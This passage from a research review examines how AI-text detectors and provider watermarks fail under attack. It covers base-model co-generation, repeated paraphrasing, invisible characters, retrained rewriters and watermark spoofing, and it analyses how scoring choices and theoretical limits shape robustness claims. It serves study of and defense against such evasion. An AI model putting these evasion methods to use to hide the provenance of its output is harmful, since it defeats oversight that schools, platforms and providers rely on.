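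Dhingra and Pruthi avoided the repeated paraphrasing by combining a closed model with an open one. Claude Opus 5 planned the answer, prompted the open base model OLMo-2-32B for passages, and assembled them with a few words of its own. Up to 90% of the words came from the base model. The attacker had no access to the detector and only prompted Claude, so the provider's restrictions didn't prevent the attack.

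Pangram's detection rate fell from 77% to 24% across four benchmarks. Quality held up on two of the benchmarks and generally stayed above 90% of Claude's own level on stories and health questions. The attack cost up to 30 times as much per answer as using Claude alone.

Borrowing text should also weaken a watermark, because the provider can only mark the words its own model writes. With 90% borrowed text, Dhingra and Pruthi estimate that a green-list detector set to flag one unmarked text in 100,000 would catch under 2% of answers on three benchmarks and 40% on the health questions. They simulated this with another model's probabilities and did not test Claude's actual watermark.

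The supply of suitable base models may shrink. Dhingra and Pruthi note that leading developers now rarely release them, and that newer base models are trained partly on machine-written text. Still, the base models they tested, which came from four families and had 7 to about 30 billion parameters, generally evaded Pangram.

### Retraining the detector

Detectors can recover when they fail only because a generator is unfamiliar. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) had models write counterparts to 100 abstracts from 2010. Shortly after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram 3.2 rated 66% of its abstracts as fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. After Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May, its accuracy on GPT-5.4 rose significantly. The researchers presume that Pangram had added examples from the new model. Before that update, an attacker could have evaded Pangram much of the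 time just by choosing GPT-5.4.

Retraining also works against a known rewriter, but it can make classifiers less accurate on unattacked texts. Gu and colleagues trained their classifiers further on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 MASH rewrites. The share of rewrites that passed as human fell from an average of about 90% to 1% or less on five kinds of writing and 12% on the sixth. Accuracy on unattacked texts fell by 18.7 points on average, mainly because it dropped from 99.7% to 30.6% on essays. The added examples contained no ordinary machine text, so the classifiers may have partly lost the ability to recognize it. Including some might have prevented much of the loss.

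If a detector is retrained to catch one rewriter, an attacker can train another. Meng and colleagues retrained a detector of news articles on 200 texts from one GradEscape rewriter, which cut the share of its texts that passed to 11.0%. A second rewriter, trained the same way, got 71.2% past the retrained detector, because random differences in training were enough to produce rewrites the detector hadn't learned to recognise. Combining three detectors helped less, since the attack on question-and-answer texts still worked about half as often as before.

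Another defense paraphrased every text, human or machine, before scoring it, to remove the differences in style that rewriters exploit. This kept evasion below 20% on the news articles, but the detector then flagged 64.3% of human articles, up from 14.8%. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from flagging most articles, human or machine. False positives rose from 0.6% to 10.0% on question-and-answer texts and stayed below 2% only on academic writing.

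Base models may be harder for detectors to handle than any single rewriter. Dhingra and Pruthi urge developers to add base-model text to their training data, while Pangram's technical report treats such text as outside the detector's scope. Base models learn to match human writing as closely as possible, so catching their output may mean flagging more human writing too.

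## How scope and scoring change the robustness conclusion

In Wang and colleagues' robustness leaderboard, the watermark kept an average of 99% of its original AUROC under attack, the trained detectors 90% and the probability-based detectors 60%. These figures depend on how the researchers scored the drop in performance, which attacks they averaged and whose texts they altered. Other reasonable choices change the gaps between the kinds of detector and reverse the ranking of the trained detectors.

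### Relative AUROC

The leaderboard ranks detectors by relative AUROC, which is a detector's AUROC under attack as a percentage of its AUROC without one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 with or without an attack, so its relative AUROC is 100% and it would rank above the watermark.

GLTR kept 48% of its AUROC, which fell from 0.845 to 0.41. An AUROC of 0.41 is worse than chance, since GLTR rates the human text as more machine-like than the AI text in 59% of pairs. The 48% figure overstates how much of its detection ability remained.

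A better measure counts only the part of the AUROC that lies above chance:

remaining margin = (AUROC under attack − 0.5) / (AUROC without attack − 0.5)

The table applies it to the leaderboard. Each AUROC under attack is the product of the values in the two columns before it. These AUROCs are approximate because some of the prompting results are for GPT-4's text, on which the detectors started from different values.

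| Detector | AUROC without attack | Relative AUROC, average | AUROC under attack | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.99 | 98% |
| SimpleAI | 0.880 | 95.6% | 0.84 | 90% |
| OpenAI detector, large | 0.886 | 92.0% | 0.81 | 82% |
| DeBERTa | 0.919 | 87.2% | 0.80 | 72% |
| DetectGPT (1 copy) | 0.687 | 79.9% | 0.55 | 26% |
| DetectGPT (10 copies, normalised) | 0.852 | 63.3% | 0.54 | 11% |
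| LogRank | 0.874 | 49.0% | 0.43 | −19% |
| GLTR | 0.845 | 48.2% | 0.41 | −27% |

The detectors rank in the same order, but the probability-based ones look much worse. A negative margin means a detector tends to score AI text as more human-like than human text, and an operator could reverse the scores only after noticing the attack.

Wang and colleagues found it counterintuitive that DetectGPT looked more robust with one reworded copy than with ten. Much of the difference arises because the one-copy version scored lower before the attacks, so its score had less room to fall. Under attack, the average AUROC is 0.55 with one copy and 0.54 with ten. The one-copy version did hold up better against typos, with an AUROC of 0.43 compared with 0.27.

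Reporting AUROC relative to its value before the attack can also make a poor result look like a gain. When the attacker reworded GPT-4's prompt, the ten-copy DetectGPT without normalisation reached 113% of its original AUROC, but this was a rise from 0.556 to only about 0.63. Before any attack, at a 5% false positive rate, it caught 2.0% of GPT-4's texts, less than the 5% that random flagging would catch. On GPT-J's text, the same detector had a lower relative AUROC of 100% but a much higher actual AUROC of 0.83.

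### What an average over attacks measures

The overall average weights the four attack families equally, so the two co-generating attacks count as much as all the paraphrasing attacks together. Someone who controls only prompts and sampling settings can't run the co-generating attacks. Excluding them raises the average for probability-based detectors from 60% to 68% and lowers the average for trained detectors from 90% to 89%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 20. DeBERTa also rises from 87% to 95% and overtakes OpenAI's large detector, which falls from 92% to 87%.

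Smaller scoring choices also change the results. The 60% counts each of DetectGPT's three versions separately, and would be 52% with only the normalised version. The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 35% across all detectors, but the eleven rows of the leaderboard average 26%. Wang and colleagues may have weighted individual measurements equally in one place and families equally in the other.

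Attacks that backfire also raise the average, though an attacker has no reason to use a method that makes the text easier to catch. OpenAI's large detector kept only 58% under editing, but it scored 105% under prompting and 107% under co-generation, so its overall average was 92%. Each family's figure also combines mild and strong versions of its attacks. GLTR, for example, averaged 39% under editing but failed almost completely on texts with many typos.

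In effect, the average describes an attacker who randomly picks a family, then an attack and a strength within it. Real attackers don't choose this way; a student probably rewords the prompt or paraphrases the essay and never inserts an invisible character. An average weighted by how often people use each attack would better estimate the ordinary risk, but Wang and colleagues had no data on that.

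An attacker who knows what works will choose the attack that gives the detector its lowest result. The lowest figure the paper prints is 25.6% for SimpleAI (a reworded prompt on GPT-J), 29.6% for OpenAI's large detector (typos that insert letters), and 43.7% for DeBERTa (the reworded prompt again), which reverses the order of these trained detectors on the leaderboard. The paper shows many other results only as curves, and some may go lower, so these figures are upper limits on the worst case.

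### Why the watermark came first

The watermark's 99% is an average over three attack families, because its prompting cell is empty. Rewording the prompt did not change the watermark's AUROC on GPT-J's text. Wang and colleagues tried the other two prompting attacks on GPT-4, to which outsiders can't add a green-list watermark.

The most important missing test is letter substitution, the strongest prompting attack in the study, against the watermark, which ranked first on the leaderboard. The watermark's green lists depend on the preceding tokens, so once the attacker has restored the original letters, the detector rebuilds different lists. If the swap affects many words, most of the signal would probably disappear. Typo co-generation is a similar attack and did not weaken the watermark, but the researchers had chosen a swap that kept the attack about as strong as their others.

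Repeating an attack can also change the conclusion about a detector's robustness without changing the attacker's access. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) passed watermarked text through a paraphraser up to five times. The texts were about 300 tokens long and came from OPT-13B, an open model with a green-list watermark. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 99.8% of them before the attack, 80.7% after one pass through Dipper and less than 20% after five. Repeatedly paraphrasing 50- or 100-token texts from a smaller model left the detector close to chance.

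The attack needs only the finished text, so, like a single paraphrase, it fits the limited threat model. Text quality fell somewhat. Human raters gave 70% of Dipper's paraphrases a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving content, and mean perplexity rose from 5.2 to 8.7 over the five passes.

The leaderboard also covers only attackers who want to hide machine text. Someone might instead want human text to carry a watermark, for example to make a provider look responsible for an offensive passage. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times and estimated the green lists that follow 181 common words. A person could use those lists to choose words and write text that the detector classified as watermarked, which lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.013. They tested a simple scheme that seeds each list from one token, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the watermarks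 companies now use.

All of this assumes that the provider adds a watermark. In the study, the researchers marked GPT-J's text themselves. Since then, the three best-known closed providers have started to mark text, but with different coverage. Google DeepMind (2024) extended SynthID to text in the Gemini app and web experience. According to Vappingo, a proofreading company, Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide and is extending this to older ones. In a 5 October update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI extended its content marking to text in the EU to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, covers eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, according to Vappingo.

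| Provider | Text with a watermark | Where a user may get text without one |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini app and web experience, since May 2024 | Gemini's programming interface, which the 2024 announcement doesn't cover |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models worldwide, since August 2026 | Older models that the company hasn't reached yet |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU, since October 2026 | ChatGPT outside the EU; the programming interface, unless the customer opts in |

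A student in the United States who uses ChatGPT, or anyone who runs an open-weight model, may therefore produce text with no watermark. The watermark's first-place ranking is irrelevant for that text, and the choice is between trained and probability-based detectors. A school would also need access to each provider's detector to check for watermarks.

### Altering human text too

Like most robustness tests, the leaderboard compares altered machine texts with unaltered human ones. SimpleAI's AUROC rose to 108% of its original value under editing, so the edits must have made the machine texts look more machine-like to SimpleAI. The test can't show whether a student's own typos would also make their writing look more machine-like.

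Shill and Nandi, in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measure this by altering both sets of texts. If H and M are the human and machine texts, and H′ and M′ are the same texts after an attack, they calculate

one-sided AUROC = AUROC(H, M′)

two-sided AUROC = AUROC(H′, M′)

They also count how many altered human texts exceed a threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered ones. They fit the threshold on half of the human texts and test it on the other half, where it flagged 1.1% before any alteration. Any large rise in false positives therefore comes from the attack, not from a badly chosen threshold.

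The table shows some of their results. The last row uses DetectRL, their second collection, and the others use RAID.

| Detector and attack | No attack | One-sided | Two-sided | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, invisible characters | 0.752 | 0.996 | 0.576 | 98% |
| Binoculars, invisible characters | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Binoculars, Dipper | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
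| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo), Dipper | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 20% |
| Binoculars, synonyms | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0% |
| RADAR, translation and back | 0.921 | 0.956 | 0.554 | 37% |

Invisible characters can shift the average log-probability detector's scores even more for human texts than for machine texts, although they seem to make the detector almost perfect on the one-sided test. On a scale where untouched human texts average 0 and untouched machine texts average 1, invisible characters raised human texts by 2.3 and machine texts by 1.4 in one of Shill and Nandi's examples. Altered machine texts then average 2.4, which is far above untouched human texts at 0 but barely above altered human texts at 2.3.

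Of the 99 combinations of detector and attack on RAID, 22 raised the AUROC on the one-sided test. On the two-sided test, none raised it and 39 lowered it significantly. On DetectRL, 17 of 63 combinations raised the AUROC on the one-sided test, and none did on the two-sided test.

A stronger scoring model did not make Fast-DetectGPT more robust to invisible characters. When Shill and Nandi replaced GPT-Neo with a pair of Falcon models, the detector's AUROC on unaltered RAID texts rose from 0.828 to 0.854, but the share of human texts with invisible characters that it flagged as AI-written rose from 2% to 99.9%.

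How worrying these false positives are depends on whether honest writers would make such changes. Nobody types an invisible character after every letter, and cleaning the text first brings the 98% false positive rate back to 1%, so the 98% is not an estimate of how often a school would accuse innocent students. Paraphrasing and translation are more realistic, since a student may draft an essay in another language and translate it. But whether the result counts as human writing depends on the school's rules, and a teacher who forbids rewriting tools might regard some of the 14% to 37% as correct detections.

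The one-sided test, which alters only the AI text, better represents an attacker who swaps synonyms. The swaps make both AI and human text look more human, so altering the human texts too restores part of the gap and raises Binoculars' AUROC from 0.67 to 0.80. But honest writers don't run their work through a thesaurus program, so 0.67 is the relevant figure for this attack. The two-sided test suits changes that both attackers and honest writers make.

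False positives also matter more when few people use AI. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are machine-written, it flags 95 machine essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged essays are machine-written. If half of the essays are machine-written, that share is 95%. Evasion makes a flag even weaker evidence against a student. If an attack lowers detection to 30% in the first case, the detector flags 30 machine essays and the same 495 human ones, so only 6% of the flagged essays are machine-written.

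In Shill and Nandi's results, detector performance also varied widely with the generator and the length of the text. On RAID's unaltered texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 for ChatGPT and 0.430 for MPT with ordinary sampling, a gap about three times the loss from its most damaging attack. When the researchers cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate at the 1% threshold fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of human texts of that length.

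### A limit on every detector

Results for particular detectors can't show whether a better one would do well. Sadasivan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any detector, including one whose designers know exactly how the attacker works. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between the distribution of human texts h and the distribution of machine texts m:

TV = ½ · Σ_x |m(x) − h(x)|

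The distance is 0 if people and the machine produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. Take a world with only three possible essays:

| Essay | Probability that a human writes it | Probability that the machine writes it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so TV is 0.2. For any rule that flags some set of essays, the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. In symbols, TPR ≤ FPR + TV. Averaging this over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and remembering that the TPR can't exceed 1, gives the limit:

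AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With TV at 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, or catch more than 21% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. The best possible detector in this example ranks C as most machine-like, then A, then B, and its AUROC is only 0.61. Catching 90% of machine texts at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem does not determine how large TV is for real text, and nobody can measure it directly because there are too many possible essays. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve. They found smaller TV for larger models, both in an artificial language where they could calculate it exactly and in estimates for versions of GPT-2. But those models learn only to imitate text. Chat models are trained further, which gives them a recognisable style that may keep TV high even as they become more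 capable. The argument therefore applies better to the base models that evade commercial detectors than to ordinary chatbots.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV when a detector succeeds. If a detector catches 90% of a generator's texts and flags 1% of human ones, then TV for those two sources is at least 0.89. A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, because the detector may have missed a difference that exists. For example, Gu and colleagues' retrained classifiers succeeded, which shows that most of the rewrites were still distinguishable from human writing.

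There is also no single human distribution. Schnell points out that a schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist using a second language write differently, and that a generator's output changes with its prompt and settings. A general-purpose detector has to separate every plausible human source from every plausible machine source, so its reliability is limited by the human and machine sources that are most alike. Each extra kind of access gives the attacker more machine distributions to choose from.

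### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but object that it applies only to a single text. Someone checking whether a bot runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the distance between the human and AI distributions over the whole collection grows towards 1 as posts accumulate, however small it is for one post.

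The three-essay world shows how fast this can happen. For n independent essays from one source, the distance is at least

TV_n ≥ 1 − (Σ_x √(m(x) · h(x)))ⁿ

The sum in brackets is 0.975 here, so for 100 essays the distance is at least 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ = 0.92. The best detector's AUROC is then at least 0.96, up from 0.61 for one essay. The number of texts needed to reach a given AUROC grows at most in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text. An attacker who halves the single-text distance may therefore force the defender to collect four times as much text.

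Chakraborty and colleagues also found that a simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source together, compared with 0.73 for one text. OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors improved from about 0.5 to 0.9 as the texts got longer. Paraphrasing lowered detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when an attacker makes the distributions of human and AI text more similar, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how a defender can use the difference that remains. But the second result depends on assumptions that essays often violate. Sentences in one essay aren't independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that dependence raises the amount of text needed for detection. A student may also write nine essays and generate the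 tenth, and averaging all ten would dilute the evidence that the tenth was generated.

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) tested detection on collections of 1 to 50 short texts from Reddit, Amazon reviews and blogs. One of its detectors, StyleDetect, measures how closely a text's style matches 100 known examples of machine writing. The table shows AUROCs for single Reddit comments under attacks that need neither the detector nor the generator's weights. TinyStyler is a small model that rewrites text in a chosen author's style.

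| Attack | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini paraphrases the text | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini imitates a given author | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Dipper | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

StyleDetect had an advantage because its examples came from the same generators as the test texts. But a control detector that had the same examples and compared meaning instead of style did much worse, so the examples alone don't explain StyleDetect's result. Against an attacker who could only use prompts, StyleDetect's performance barely dropped.

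Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a rewriting model to evade detection by imitating a particular person's writing from a few samples. They then trained it further against a detector built to recognise its output. An attacker needs much more than prompts to do this. The rewriter got single texts past all nine detectors in the study. On Reddit, detection improved as comments accumulated, but the rewriter stayed hard to detect with up to 50. On blogs, which differ more from the Reddit posts it had learned from, five texts were enough to detect it. Five were also enough to detect a generator trained only to evade Fast-DetectGPT.

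Reddit comments in the test averaged 58 tokens, so fifty of them total about 2,900 tokens, the length of a long essay. A school or a platform often has that much text from one person. However, Rivera Soto and colleagues report the best of the nine detectors at each sample size, and to match those results a school would have to know in advance which detector that was. Averaging scores over more texts helps only if the detector tends to rate machine text as less human than human text. If it tends to do the opposite, as GLTR does after typos are added, averaging makes it more consistently wrong.

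Judging more text may not protect an innocent person whose writing resembles a machine's. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Ten more essays by one of these writers would probably get similar scores, which would make a doubtful false accusation look more certain. Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging many documents, partly to reduce false positives, but this only helps when the errors vary from text to text, rather than recurring across a person's writing.

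### Which claims each test supports

The table assumes a fixed false positive rate unless it names another score.

| Scope of the test | Claim it supports | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text from one generator | How well the detector finds that generator's ordinary output | How it does on other generators or after any change to the text |
| Limited attacker, average relative AUROC | How much of its starting score a detector loses over the chosen list of attacks | Whether the detector was any good to begin with, and how it does against the best attack |
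| Limited attacker, lowest detection rate over the attacks | If detection fails, attackers with more access can succeed too | If detection holds, whether it would hold against someone who can query the detector |
| Attacker who can query the detector or train a substitute | Risk from people with time, money and a known target | How many such people there are |
| Attacker with the detector's weights or watermark key | Risk of publishing the detector; a detector that withstands this should also withstand weaker attackers on the same budget | Whether a better attack exists |
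| Same change to human and machine texts | Whether the score follows authorship or the change itself | How often honest writers make that change |
| Watermark, with the provider's help | Whether text from that provider is still recognisable after the attacks tried | Who wrote a text without a mark |
| Many texts from one source | Whether a whole account or body of work looks machine-made | Which single text came from a machine, and whether the writer's own style causes the score |
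| Limit from total variation | The best that any detector could do at a given distance | What the distance is for real writers and generators |
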